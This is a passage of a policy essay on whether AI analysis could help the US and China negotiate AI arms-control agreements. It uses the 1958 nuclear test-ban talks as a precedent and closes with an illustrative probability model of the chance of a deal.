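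The Chinese experts who met in Hong Kong rejected a slowdown, but some of them said what kind of argument they would listen to. Replying to Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Gong said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Both positions leave room for evidence. If Chinese and American laboratories each produced the same dangerous behaviour in their own models, Gong could not attribute the finding to an American company's commercial interests.

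Real incidents will probably persuade more people than simulations. A simulated crisis depends on assumptions about how governments behave, and its builders can get an alarming or a comforting result by changing a few of them. There are hardly any past wars fought with AI to check the result against. Simulations would be more useful for finding situations officials had not considered than for estimating how likely a war is.

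### Evasion scenarios faster than tests

AI can also make an agreement harder to reach. Albert Latter proposed decoupling in 1959 from a calculation alone, and engineers then took years to find its practical limits. An AI system could propose many evasion schemes like this in an afternoon, including new ways to disguise a training run or split it between countries.

If AI produces 50 plausible schemes a year and engineers can test ten, 120 will remain untested after three years. An opponent of the treaty can cite a different one at every hearing, and its supporters cannot honestly call any of them impossible. Even if AI doubled the speed of testing, 90 would remain untested.

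Rejecting such schemes out of hand would be a mistake, because some will work and a cheating state can use the same software to find them. Instead, a rule could require anyone who raises a scheme to estimate what it would cost, how many people would have to keep the secret and how much forbidden work it would allow. The governments of 1958 never told their experts the smallest violation that mattered. Negotiators could agree on that figure at the start and set aside any scheme that stays below it.

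### Distrust of the other side's model

Each government would have reason to doubt an analysis from the other's AI. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. A government with this view is unlikely to let a Chinese model judge whether China is complying, and Beijing has no more reason to trust an American model.

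Evidence supports some of this distrust. A team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies tested seven language models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios for its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025). The models differed in how readily they recommended escalation, and they tended to recommend less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Those models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the study shows that the choice of model can affect the advice even when nobody has tampered with the model.

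Each side could run its own model on the same data and compare the results. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes. If each is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 per cent. If half of each model's errors are shared, both will be wrong in at least 5 per cent. Models trained on much the same internet text probably share many errors, so agreement between an American and a Chinese model would be weaker evidence than it looks.

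The comparison can be more useful when the two models disagree, because specialists can trace the difference to a particular assumption or reading of the data. Governments then know where the difference lies, but they may still not agree on an answer, as the 1959 quarrel over stations in the seismic shadow zone showed.

### What a joint analysis would need

Both governments would first have to agree on the question to be analyzed and the standard of proof. They would then need to give their analysts the same data and a way to show that nobody had altered it. Each side should be able to repeat the whole analysis on its own computers, which probably means using models whose weights both can download. People from both countries would need to be able to follow the reasoning without the AI, at least for the steps the conclusion depends on. Where the specialists could not agree, the report should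 state each position and what evidence would resolve the disagreement.

Yevgeni Fedorov's refusal in 1958 to sign a report listing several options suggests that the last condition would be politically difficult. AI cannot protect scientists whose governments have told them what to conclude.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, but the panel may not suit the task because its mandate covers only civilian AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. They summarise existing research without recommending policies.

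The panel could give American and Chinese negotiators a shared account of what researchers know about loss of control. It is much less suited to examining secret records or military systems. It also has a political disadvantage, because the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. Xi has urged the UN to lead on AI and has proposed a separate world organisation, which Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* describes as part of an effort to present China as an alternative to the United States. Washington may therefore see any UN finding as coming from its rival's preferred forum.

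A small group of specialists under the new bilateral dialogue looks more practical. Chan stresses that Chinese participation depends on approval from the top leadership, which an official dialogue provides. The seismologists who prepared the test-ban network are a better model than the UN panel because they came from rival states, worked on shared recordings and tested their methods before anyone had to sign a treaty. American and Chinese specialists could start with records of incidents that are already public.

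### A ceiling on what analysis can achieve

Suppose that a deal needs compatible interests, agreed facts and acceptable access. If *I* is the chance of the first, *F* the chance of the second given the first, and *A* the chance of the third given the other two, the chance of a deal is

*P* = *I* × *F* × *A*

The values in the table are invented, and nobody has a good way to measure them.

| Situation | *I* | *F* | *A* | Chance of a deal |
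|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| AI helps settle the facts | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9% |
| AI also makes access acceptable | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 16% |
| Analysis also makes interests more compatible | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 32% |

Going from 5 to 16 per cent would more than triple the chance of a deal, which is a large gain for a technical programme. But as long as *I* stays at 0.2, even perfect analysis and perfectly safe inspections could not raise the chance above 20 per cent. A low value of *I* seems right for a treaty that limits AI development. Chan, who favours the talks, calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

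But *I* can change, because governments form their interests partly from beliefs about what a weapon will do for them, and those beliefs can be wrong. If American and Chinese officials became convinced that neither country could control the system it was racing to build, winning the race would appeal to them much less. In the last row of the table, doubling *I* adds about 16 percentage points, compared with 11 from settling the facts and easing access together.

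This reply is correct but incomplete, because analysis can also push interests apart. A study showing that the first country to automate AI research would gain a lasting military advantage would give both governments a reason to hurry. An accurate measurement of the American lead might make Washington more willing to bargain before the lead shrank, or more determined to tighten the chip controls. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, already thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage. Better information about the risks would not by itself make that arrangement attractive to China.

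The same formula gives smaller agreements a better chance. Neither government wants the other to mistake a runaway program for an attack, so *I* might be 0.8 for a working incident channel. With the facts and access still at 0.5 each, the chance of success is 20 per cent. Raising both to 0.9 takes it to about 65 per cent, a gain of 45 percentage points, while the same improvement in analysis and access adds only 11 for the treaty on development.
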